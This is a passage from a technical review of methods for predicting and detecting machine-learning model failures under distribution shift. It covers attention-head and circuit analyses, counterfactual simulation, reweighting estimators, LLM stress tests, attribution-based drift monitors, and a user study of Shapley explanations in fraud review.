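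The settings can't help at all with the team's other collection, 79 language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. These models turned statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. A sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" separates the two rules, because only the main-clause rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The team looked for heads that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and found them in 59 models. Of these, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. Those figures imply the following counts:

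| | Main-clause rule | First-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

An auditor who flagged every model without the head would catch 12 of the 26 failures (46%) and clear 45 of the 53 sound models (85%). These two rates add up to 131%, compared with 100% for guessing. The absence of the head therefore does help predict failure, but the auditor would still miss more than half of the failures.

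### A sign of the rule, but not always its cause

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make the models follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 points on average. On new strings, the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave violations more attention, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Other heads, which the team calls sign-matching, favoured violations only if the string as a whole had too many closing brackets. Models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the change.

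The new strings all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head favours the positions that don't break the nesting rule. This may be why the head interferes with rejecting these strings. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either by-products of learning the rule or components that malfunction on new data. In the question-forming models, disabling the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than a point.

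In the bracket experiment, disabling the two types of head had opposite effects only when the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. An auditor would have only the familiar strings, and when the team sorted heads by their behaviour on those, disabling either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones.

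Still, a pattern inside a model can predict its behaviour without causing it. Likewise, attribution scores can describe a model's response badly, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, but might still correlate with failure across many models. To find out, an auditor would need a large set of similar models whose behaviour on new data is known, as Li and colleagues had.

### Checking the steps behind a single answer

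Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer a particular new question correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A model could solve this by checking whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one. Earlier research had proposed such steps for each task, and a search method can locate where the model's activations (its internal numbers) encode the result of each step.

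Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these locations as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and copy the activations that encode one intermediate result, such as "above the lower amount".
2. Paste them into a run on a familiar question that the model is known to answer correctly, leaving everything else alone.
3. Work out what the answer should now be if the pasted result means what the model's answer to the new question implies, and check whether the model gives it.
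4. Repeat with $k$ familiar questions and record how often the answers match.

The score for a new question $x$ is

$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{actual answer}_i=\text{expected answer}_i\bigr]$$

If the pasted result has its usual effect in many other contexts, the model has probably gone through its usual steps, which usually lead to a correct answer. The method needs no label for the new question. But a model that cleanly computes the wrong intermediate result would also get a high score.

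Value probing takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier on familiar data to predict the intermediate result from the same activations, then uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Confidence should be low when the activations for a new question fall between two values or far from all of them.

The team changed the inputs in ten ways that should not affect the correct answer, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives one change per task. Here AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt.

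| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Model's own confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence, new language for names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
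| Exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved AUC-ROC over earlier baselines by an average of 13.84%. Value probing beat the best version of the model's own confidence on only five of the ten.

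The advantage of counterfactual simulation depends on how well researchers understand the task. The method was nearly perfect on the person-identification task, whose steps are well known. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to law, the team knew only that all were multiple choice, and the gain over confidence was 0.04. Knowing how to read the output also mattered. A generic version of the method, which compares the first few words of the answers, scored only 0.62 on the currency change.

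An auditor could use these scores to decide which answers a person should check. The scores rank answers but don't directly estimate how many are wrong. They also don't cover concept shift, since none of the changes altered the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role in the model's answers are the most robust predictors. This seems to conflict with the finding about sign-matching heads, but Huang and colleagues compared answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues compared many models. Huang and colleagues also found that a causal role is not enough, because some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

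### Comparing circuits across familiar domains

An auditor choosing between models before any new inputs arrive could check whether each one works the same way across the kinds of data she already has. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, do this with circuits, the small parts of a network that do most of the work for a given class. They extract a circuit for each class in each domain, for example for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons. With $c$ classes, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and for class $j$ in another. Their score is

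$$\text{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

It is high when the dog circuit stays much the same across domains and differs from the horse circuit.

The team applied the score to 48 image classifiers, each trained on three visual styles and tested on a fourth. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles. On two larger collections, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for held-out accuracy. The practical gain was smaller. When the unseen style was cartoons, an auditor using the score would have had to shortlist five models to include the best one, compared with seven using held-out accuracy.

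The score also needs several familiar domains. With only one, the rank correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score would be of little use for a model audited on data from a single hospital. Banerjee and colleagues prove that ranking errors shrink as the number of domains grows, but the proof assumes that the domains are random draws from the same population as future ones. It also assumes that models with higher scores are more accurate after a shift, which they checked only by experiment. Models trained by the same method tended to have similar scores and similar accuracy, but the comparison has no baseline that uses training settings alone. Such a baseline was the best predictor for bracket models with familiar settings.

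### Estimating accuracy without new labels

A lender who doesn't yet know which new applicants will repay can estimate the model's error rate on them by reweighting the old cases to match the mix of new applicants. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of low-income applicants and 5% of high-income ones. If half the audited applicants had low incomes, the error rate in the audit was 12.5%. If 80% of the new applicants have low incomes, the estimated error rate for them is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

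Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, extend this to many features at once. Their method, EPA, sorts the values of each feature, and of the model's output, into ten ranges. It then looks for weights on the audit cases that make the share of cases in each range match the new data. Many sets of weights can do this, so EPA picks the one closest to equal weights. The weight on case $i$ has the form

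$$\lambda_i=\frac{\exp\langle\xi,\Phi(x_i)\rangle}{\sum_j\exp\langle\xi,\Phi(x_j)\rangle}$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ records which ranges the case falls into and $\xi$ contains one adjustable number per range. The weighted average error on the audit cases is the estimate. The auditor needs labelled audit data and unlabelled new inputs, but only the model's outputs.

The estimate can fail badly when a correlation between features disappears. Suppose the toy model outputs feature 1, the correct answer is feature 2, and all four combinations of the two features become equally common. Each feature is still +1 half the time, and so is the output. EPA therefore leaves the weights equal and estimates 100% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 50%.

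A standard theorem that the paper builds on shows what went wrong. If $\epsilon_Q$ is the true error rate on the new data and $\epsilon_{P^*}$ the estimate, then

$$|\epsilon_Q-\epsilon_{P^*}|\le \text{disc}+\lambda$$

$\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model of the same type could achieve on the reweighted audit data and the new data. EPA assumes $\lambda$ is small. In the toy case it is zero, because a model that outputs feature 2 is always right. The other term, disc, is the largest difference between the two datasets in how often a pair of models disagrees. The models that output feature 1 and feature 2 never disagree on the audit data, but they disagree on half of the new data. So disc is ½, and the estimate's error equals the theorem's bound. Finer matching wouldn't help, because the audit data contain no mixed cases to give more weight to.

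Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on 292 shifts made by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. The audit data was one side of the split plus a tenth of the other, and the remaining nine tenths were the new data. The audit data therefore always included some cases of the new kind, which favours any reweighting method. They measured error as the average gap between the predicted probability and the true label, and EPA's estimates were off by 0.007 to 0.014 on average, depending on how much the shift hurt the model. EPA detected 76.5% of the shifts that raised the error and gave false alarms for 5.6% of the others, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 171%. The sum was 159% for a common alternative, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and derives weights from it.

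EPA was also tested on census data from different US states and years. Every shift in this test was harmful, so false alarms were impossible, and EPA detected 97.8% of the shifts. The size of its errors is more informative. For shifts that raised the model's error by 0.24 to 0.34, EPA's estimate was off by 0.055 on average, and the other methods were off by at least 0.163.

### Stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made an influential case for testing models on deliberately altered inputs. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The bracket models are an example. Held-out data can't distinguish such models, so an auditor has to create inputs on which they behave differently.

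A stress test makes a chosen change to many inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. Unlike querying a model near one input, it can make large changes to several features at once. The auditor needs to know the correct answers to the altered inputs, so many tests use changes that don't affect the answer, such as typos. Others use tasks where a computer can work out the new answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests language models on predicting the output of short programs, then changes the programs' inputs or rewrites the programs without changing what they do. Accuracy generally fell a little after these changes, but it fell substantially for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

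*Brittlebench* (2026) alters the wording of prompts instead. Typing errors and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, had the largest drop despite a high starting accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models from word-level changes, but its accuracy held up fairly well when padding was added around the prompt. Newer models have since replaced these commercial systems, so the exact figures are now of limited use, but anyone can run the same tests on the newer models.

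A drop in accuracy measured at one level of shift doesn't show how a model will cope with a milder or more severe one. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore alters inputs by increasing amounts and reports a "collapse point", where a model's performance first collapses relative to its own baseline. An auditor who expects a mild shift could accept a model that collapses only under severe changes.

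The main weakness of stress tests is that they cover only the changes someone thinks to test. Attributions could help by suggesting which features to alter.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Data from after the shift | Labels | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | Outputs or gradients | None | None | Which features are fragile |
| Attention patterns | Internals | None for the audited model | Results for similar models, to validate the pattern | Rules the model might have learned |
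| Counterfactual simulation | Internals, with the ability to edit them | Inputs | Familiar cases that the model gets right | Steps the model uses |
| Circuit alignment | Internals | None | Classes of familiar cases in several domains | Domains similar to future ones |
| EPA | Outputs | Inputs | Familiar cases | That old cases resemble new ones |
| Stress tests | Outputs | None | Answers to altered inputs | Likely changes |
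| Accuracy on a few new cases | Outputs | A few inputs | Answers to those inputs | None |

Attributions are among the easiest methods to apply, which helps explain their popularity. Stress tests also require the auditor to know what is likely to change, but they measure the failure itself. EPA doesn't require the auditor to guess what will change, but it can't be applied until new inputs arrive.

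### From small models to frontier models

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of models should meet the standards of a scientific claim. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible across runs and small changes in the data. It should also predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. For example, the prediction that accuracy will fall by 18 points at a hospital without text tags is easier to test than the claim that the model looks at the lungs.

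They give the example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to male doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and only new data can show which. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention fails all three, including prediction. This judgement of attention seems too harsh, at least for small models, given the results on bracket strings and questions.

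Two years earlier, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic had expressed a similar ambition in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained a second network to break down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, into millions of patterns that each ideally stand for one concept. They hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in deployment. For this to work, the patterns have to keep their meaning on new kinds of data. The team was encouraged that patterns learned from text alone also responded to images of the same things, and that a pattern for security flaws responded both to discussions of flaws and to flawed code.

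Templeton and colleagues called these observations very preliminary and wrote that their work had not shown that any of the patterns were useful for safety. A pattern for deception may be active only because the model is reading about lies. Lee and colleagues cite a later case in which a pattern for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Researchers have tested these predictions on models much smaller than frontier models. The bracket models had 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, the question-forming models about 19 million, and Llama-3-8B about 8 billion. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder in large models, where a single attention head matters less and nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned. They also needed many trained models to show that a pattern predicts behaviour, and a developer can't train a frontier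 model hundreds of times. However, larger models may vary less between training runs, which would reduce the problem.

The advantage of Huang and colleagues' method fell from 0.23 on person identification to 0.04 on exam questions, which suggests that it may shrink as tasks become more realistic. Knowing part of a mechanism still helped a little. An outside auditor can't use these methods on a frontier model behind a vendor's interface unless the vendor grants access to the model's internals, but she can run stress tests, which need only the model's answers.

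## Comparing attributions before and after deployment

Once a model is in use, an auditor can compute attributions on the inputs it receives and compare them with those from the audit. This detects a shift only after it has happened, but it can still give an early warning when correct answers arrive late, as they do with loans. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon and Google offer monitoring tools that track attributions and treat a change as a possible sign of worse performance. The paper also says it is unclear when such a change reliably indicates that performance has dropped.

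### Telling old attributions from new ones

*Explanation Shift* introduced the best-developed version of this idea, and its lead author took it further in a doctoral thesis, Mougan Navarro (2025), *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. An explanation shift is a difference between the distribution of attributions on old data and on new data. To measure it, the auditor trains a second model, the detector:

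1. Compute attributions for old cases that were not in the model's training data.
2. Compute attributions for the new cases with the same model.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a case's attributions alone whether the case is old or new.
4. Test the classifier on cases held back from its own training and record its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old one.

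An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two periods, and a higher AUC means a larger shift. The procedure doesn't need correct answers for the new cases. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its weights also show which features' attributions have changed.

### What a change in attributions implies

With a fixed baseline, completeness means that every prediction equals a constant plus the sum of its attributions. So if the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of attributions must change too. But the distribution of attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, as Mougan Navarro shows with the model $f=x_1+x_2$. In the audit data, feature 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and feature 2 between 1 and 2. After deployment, the two features swap ranges.

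The predictions have the same distribution in both periods. They lie between 1 and 3 and are most often near 2. (The thesis calls this distribution uniform, but the sum of two such features is triangular. The argument works either way.) With the audit data as baseline, the marginal SHAP scores are

$$\phi_1=x_1-0.5,\qquad \phi_2=x_2-1.5$$

Both scores average zero at the audit. After the swap, feature 1's score averages +1 and feature 2's averages −1. These changes cancel in the sum, so an auditor who watches only the predictions would miss them.

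The alarm depends on keeping the old baseline. If the new data were the baseline, both scores would again be spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, and the detector would detect no change.

The usefulness of this alarm is also debatable. In the thesis, the correct answer is still $x_1+x_2$ plus some noise after the swap, so the model is as accurate as before. The alarm would help an auditor who wants to know what drives the outputs, but it would be a false alarm for one who wants to know whether accuracy has fallen.

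Comparing attributions is clearly better than comparing inputs when the model ignores the feature that shifted. In one synthetic test, Mougan Navarro shifted an irrelevant feature by one standard deviation. A statistical test on that feature detected the shift, but tests on the predictions and attributions correctly found no change, because the model's behaviour had not changed.

Another test changed only the relation between two features that the model had learned to multiply. They were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Statistical tests on 50,000 cases from each period found no change in either feature alone (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60) but did find a change in each feature's attributions (p-values below $10^{-147}$). For an exact product of independent features that average zero, each feature's attribution is $x_1x_2/2$, so the average attribution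 is zero in the old data and 0.1 in the new data. Computing the correlation between the two features would have revealed the same change, but with 21 features there are 210 correlations to check, and many of them may not matter to the model.

For a linear model, attributions add much less, because the score $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is just the input, moved and rescaled. The scores therefore give a detector no information beyond what is in the inputs the model uses.

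The detector misses concept shift entirely, because attributions don't depend on the correct answers. Mougan Navarro acknowledges this and suggests that attributions can still help once new correct answers arrive. An auditor could then train a second model on the new answers and compare its attributions with the first model's. She could also measure accuracy directly then, so the comparison would mainly help her understand what has changed.

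Comparing attributions can also miss a broken correlation, as EPA did. If the toy model outputs feature 1 and the correct answer follows feature 2, accuracy halves, but the predictions and the marginal SHAP scores keep the same distributions. Conditional SHAP scores recomputed on the new data would change, but they would change in the same way if the correct answer followed feature 1 and the model were still perfect.

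| Change after release | Each input alone | Predictions | Marginal SHAP, old baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unused feature moves | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Two features swap ranges, and the model adds them | Changed | Same | Changed | Same |
| Two features become correlated, and the model multiplies them | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |
| The toy correlation breaks, and the answer follows the feature the model ignores | Same | Same | Same | Falls to 50% |
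| The correct answers flip in the toy data | Same | Same | Same | Falls to 0% |

In the second and third rows, the model computes the right rule before and after the shift. Real models only approximate the right rule, often badly on unfamiliar inputs, so a change in attributions may well accompany a loss of accuracy. But the change can also occur without any loss, and accuracy can collapse even when attributions stay the same.

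### Tests against other detectors

Mougan Navarro compared the detector with several alternatives. In a synthetic test, he gradually raised the correlation between two features that the model multiplied. In a test on US census income data, he trained models on one racial group, then tested them on data with a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each detector's output and the size of the shift. A correlation of 1 is best.

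| What the detector compares | Synthetic data | Census, logistic regression | Census, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

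The attribution detector was the only one to score at least 0.98 in all three columns. However, its lead was small over the distance between predictions, which can be computed without attributions. The classifier on inputs may have scored low because of the type of classifier used. The attribution detector was a logistic regression, and a logistic regression on the raw inputs can't detect a change in correlation when each feature's average stays the same, though a more flexible classifier could.

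Comparing importance rankings, as Amazon's tool does, worked worst on the census data. A ranking discards the size of the scores. For example, when the two features in $f=x_1+x_2$ swap ranges, both aggregate SHAP values rise from 0.25 to 1, but the features stay tied, so the ranking doesn't change.

Another experiment used models trained on 2014 census data from California and compared their attributions with those for 2018 data from each US state and Puerto Rico. For a model that predicts whether someone has a job, the AUC was below 0.60 for most states. For a model that predicts whether someone has moved house in the past year, the AUC was below 0.70 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where attributions for citizenship had changed most. An auditor could use these results to decide what to investigate first.

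An auditor cannot tell from the attribution detector's alarm whether the model has become less accurate on the new data. These experiments compare the alarm with the size or source of a shift, so they don't show how many harmful shifts the detector would catch or how many harmless ones would trigger it. Amoukou and colleagues reported both figures for their reweighting method, which makes it easier to judge as a warning. Mougan Navarro says that the attribution detector cannot predict a loss of performance. To predict such a loss, the thesis instead uses the model's estimated uncertainty, and computes attributions only to trace where that uncertainty comes from.

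### Alarms that come from the monitoring itself

An auditor also has to decide how high an AUC should trigger an alarm, and no single threshold suits every model. In one comparison on the census data, the same shift produced AUCs from 0.52 to 0.63, depending on the model and the type of detector. Decision trees that made only one or two successive splits hardly responded to the shift.

Statistical significance is a poor threshold for large organisations. If the detector is tested on 500 cases from each period, chance typically moves the AUC about 0.02 away from 0.5. With 50,000 cases from each period, chance moves it only about 0.002. An AUC of 0.51 would then be highly significant, even though the change behind it might be trivial.

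Random baselines can also cause false alarms. Suppose a linear model has 20 independent, normally distributed features, and the auditor draws a fresh baseline of 100 rows from the same population for each period. The baseline means differ slightly by chance, which shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. The typical AUC would be only about 0.54 with one feature, but with 20 the shifts add up and raise it to about 0.67, even though the applicants haven't changed. That is as high as the AUC for many US states in the census experiments. Those experiments avoided the problem because their version of TreeSHAP takes its averages from records stored in the trees. An auditor who samples a baseline should save the rows and reuse them.

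Attributions may become less trustworthy on new data. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise animals in wildlife camera photographs and tested them on cameras at new locations. They used Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps of the image regions that matter most to a network's later layers. A score for how faithfully the maps reflected the model fell from 0.78 on familiar locations to 0.58 on new ones. Some maps highlighted tree branches even when the model had identified the animal correctly. The result may not carry over to SHAP, but it makes an alarm harder to interpret, since a changed map could mean that the model is relying on something new or that the map has become a worse description of the model.

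### Multiplying importance by shift

In the worked examples, multiplying each feature's importance by the size of its shift does not predict whether accuracy will drop. When two features swap ranges, the products are large because both features are important and both move by a full unit, but the model stays accurate. When the toy correlation breaks, accuracy halves even though the products are zero, because neither feature's own distribution moves.

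Decker and colleagues tested a simple version of the rule on real data. It keeps a feature's attribution if a statistical test finds that the feature has shifted and sets it to zero otherwise, so it ignores how large the shift is. They also tested the absolute difference between a case's attributions before and after the shift, which is closer to what the commercial tools track. They compared both with their own method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE):

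1. Pair new inputs with old ones so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible.
2. Assume that the two inputs in a pair have the same correct answer.
3. Start from the old input and switch its features to their new values one at a time. Record how much each switch raises the model's loss, which is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions.
4. Average each feature's effect over all orders.

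The result is a Shapley value that divides the estimated change in loss among the feature shifts. In the example with swapped ranges, moving only feature 1 makes the prediction wrong by +1, moving only feature 2 makes it wrong by −1, and moving both makes it right again. With squared error as the loss, feature 1 adds 1 if it moves first and removes 1 if it moves second, so its average score is zero. Feature 2 also scores zero. XPE correctly indicates no harm, whereas multiplying each feature's importance by its shift would flag both features.

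To compare the methods on images, the team introduced a measure called shift-faithfulness. Suppose scratches on a camera lens damage a picture, and a method blames certain pixels for the model's worse performance. If the method is right, repairing those pixels should help most. The measure repairs many random sets $K$ of pixels, all of the same size, and computes

$$\operatorname{corr}_K\Bigl(\sum_{i\in K}\phi_i,\; L(x')-L(x'_K)\Bigr)$$

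Here $\phi_i$ is the blame assigned to pixel $i$, $L(x')$ is the model's loss on the damaged picture, and $L(x'_K)$ is its loss after the repair. A value of 1 means the blame matches the actual recovery perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

The tests covered eight kinds of damage, such as fog, spatter and changes in brightness. Averaged over all eight, the results were as follows:

| Images | Importance times shift | Difference in attributions | XPE |
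|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Clothing | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Organ scans | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

In most of these tests, the two simpler methods gave almost no information about which changed pixels had caused the harm. A second test gave similar results. The team removed the 5% of pixels to which a method attributed the most harm, retrained the model, and measured how much of the original loss remained. For digits, 37% of the loss remained with XPE, but with importance times shift the loss grew to 187% of its original size. For chest X-rays, XPE helped little, leaving 96% of the loss, and importance times shift made the loss five times as large.

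The setup favoured XPE to some extent. XPE assumes that the shift doesn't change what a picture shows. This is true of lens damage, and more than 85% of XPE's pairs shared a correct answer. The simpler methods were also at a disadvantage because they explained the model's predictions rather than its loss. Importance times shift might do better if it used attributions of the loss and the actual size of each shift.

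Results on tabular data are more relevant to a lender, and they were poor for every method. The team took four datasets, deleted a quarter of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then checked whether each method's attribution to that column matched the actual change in loss from case to case. Across eight tests (two models per dataset), the correlation for XPE was 0.43 in one and at most 0.12 in the others. For importance times shift, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.06. A variant of XPE that measures the model's uncertainty instead of its estimated loss did somewhat better in several tests, reaching 0.42 in one.

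XPE assumes that each answer has nearly the same probability of being correct for both inputs in a pair. Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated loss is close to the true one under this assumption, but XPE can fail badly when the assumption is wrong. If the correct answers flip while the inputs stay the same, the inputs still match perfectly and XPE estimates no loss.

### Dividing a known loss among its causes

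Once the correct answers for the new cases arrive, an auditor can measure the drop in accuracy and ask what caused it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also uses Shapley values, but its players are the parts of the process that generates the data. One part might be the age distribution of patients, another how vital signs depend on age, and another how survival depends on both. The value of a set of parts is the change in the model's loss when only those parts switch to their new distributions.

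Suppose a model outputs $x$. In the old data, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is also $x$. In the new data, $x$ has mean 2 and the correct answer is $x/2$, so the model's squared error is $x^2/4$.

| What has changed | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the inputs | 0 |
| Only the correct answer | 0.25 |
| Both | 1.25 |

Changing the inputs adds 0 if they change first and 1 if they change second, so their share is the average, 0.5. The correct answer's share is 0.75. The shift in inputs is harmless on its own, but it increases the error caused by the outdated rule. A method that uses only inputs and attributions would have to assign the entire increase in error to the inputs.

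Zhang and colleagues also tested such a method, which scaled the aggregate SHAP values of the shifted features to add up to the measured loss. In their synthetic data, a hidden shortcut was strongly linked to the correct answer, and the model relied mostly on the feature that best revealed the shortcut. When the link changed, the SHAP method could not assign any of the loss to that change, and they write that it "completely fails". Audits for shortcuts are meant to anticipate this kind of loss.

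Their own method identified the right cause in these tests. In a more realistic case, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on hospitals in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of that rise to patients' ages. Age was a known cause, because they had created much of the age difference by removing older patients from the Midwest data. When they added more older Midwest patients and retrained the model, the rise in the Brier score shrank by 36.6%, a bigger improvement than they got by retraining with the 250 available patients from the South.

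The method requires labelled cases from both periods and a diagram of which variables cause which. A different diagram can produce different shares from the same data and the same loss. The method also estimates the effect of each part by reweighting old cases, so it can't handle kinds of cases that are missing from the old data.

Without labels, she can still attribute a change in a model's average output to changes in the make-up of the population. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) does this using subgroups defined by a decision tree. Suppose a lender's tree gives people without a job a score of 0.2, workers on low incomes 0.4, and other workers 0.8. At the audit, 80% of applicants have jobs and half of those have low incomes, so the average score is 0.52. A year later, 60% have jobs and a quarter of those have low incomes, so the average is 0.50.

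The average has barely moved, but the fall in employment alone would have lowered it to 0.44, and the rise in workers' incomes alone would have raised it to 0.60. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be applied gives −0.09 for employment and +0.07 for income, which add up to the actual change of −0.02. Unlike a SHAP score for a single applicant, these figures describe changes in the population that an overseer can check against other records.

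For models more complicated than a single tree, Bewley and colleagues choose or build one tree that captures as much of the change as possible and report the rest as unexplained. On 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. They also reweighted the data to change one subgroup's share at a time, and found that the effects on the average prediction had a median correlation above 0.998 with the attributions.

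That is far better than the results for loss on tabular data, but the task is easier. The auditor can run the model on every old and new case, so she knows exactly how the predictions changed, whereas the change in loss depends on answers she doesn't have. The lender's +0.07 for income shows that more workers now fall in a group the model scores highly, but the tree contains no information about whether they will repay as often as that group did before.

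## What overseers conclude from attributions and what they can verify

People who act on attributions often did not compute them. A fraud analyst may see a few scores next to a suspicious payment, and a regulator may see only what the company sends. The scores can improve their decisions, or just make them more confident in decisions they would have made anyway.

### Reviewing single cases

In April 2026, researchers from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. Only five of the people were professional fraud analysts, though 25 already knew about Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets, including ones on loan applications, health risks in pregnancy and real card payments.

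For each case, a reviewer saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Usually they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer then chose "risk" or "no risk", stated how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The team varied how it filled in missing features when computing the Shapley values and kept the rest of the screen the same. Some cases came with no explanation, as a control.

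The results are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 for accuracy or confidence means that reviewers were more accurate or more confident with the explanation than with none. The ratios for clarity compare each explanation with the average explanation.

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
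| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From an altered case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy figures differs significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. Confidence rose, most clearly with mean values, conditional SHAP and altered cases. A ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence to 61%. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is a bit too strong, because four of the eight confidence ratios, including the one for ordinary marginal SHAP, don't differ significantly from 1. Clarity was also a poor guide to confidence, since reviewers found the last version in the table confusing but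 still became somewhat more confident with it.

The study can't rule out a modest effect on accuracy. If reviewers get 80% of cases right without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the version with the best accuracy runs from about 77% to 87%. A company might care a lot about a gain of seven points, and finding or excluding one would take a larger study.

Whether the model was right mattered far more. The larger its error on a case, the less likely the reviewer was to decide correctly (an odds ratio of 0.19), while the reviewer's confidence fell much less (0.80). Some of this is probably because the same cases are hard for models and people, but it still suggests that reviewers seldom corrected the model's mistakes, with or without a bar chart.

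The researchers interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. That is plausible, but they don't report whether explanations made people agree more often with wrong outputs, which would test it directly. Depending on the dataset, 62% to 90% of participants also said they had no special knowledge of the subject, and a credit officer might spot an implausible reason that they would miss.

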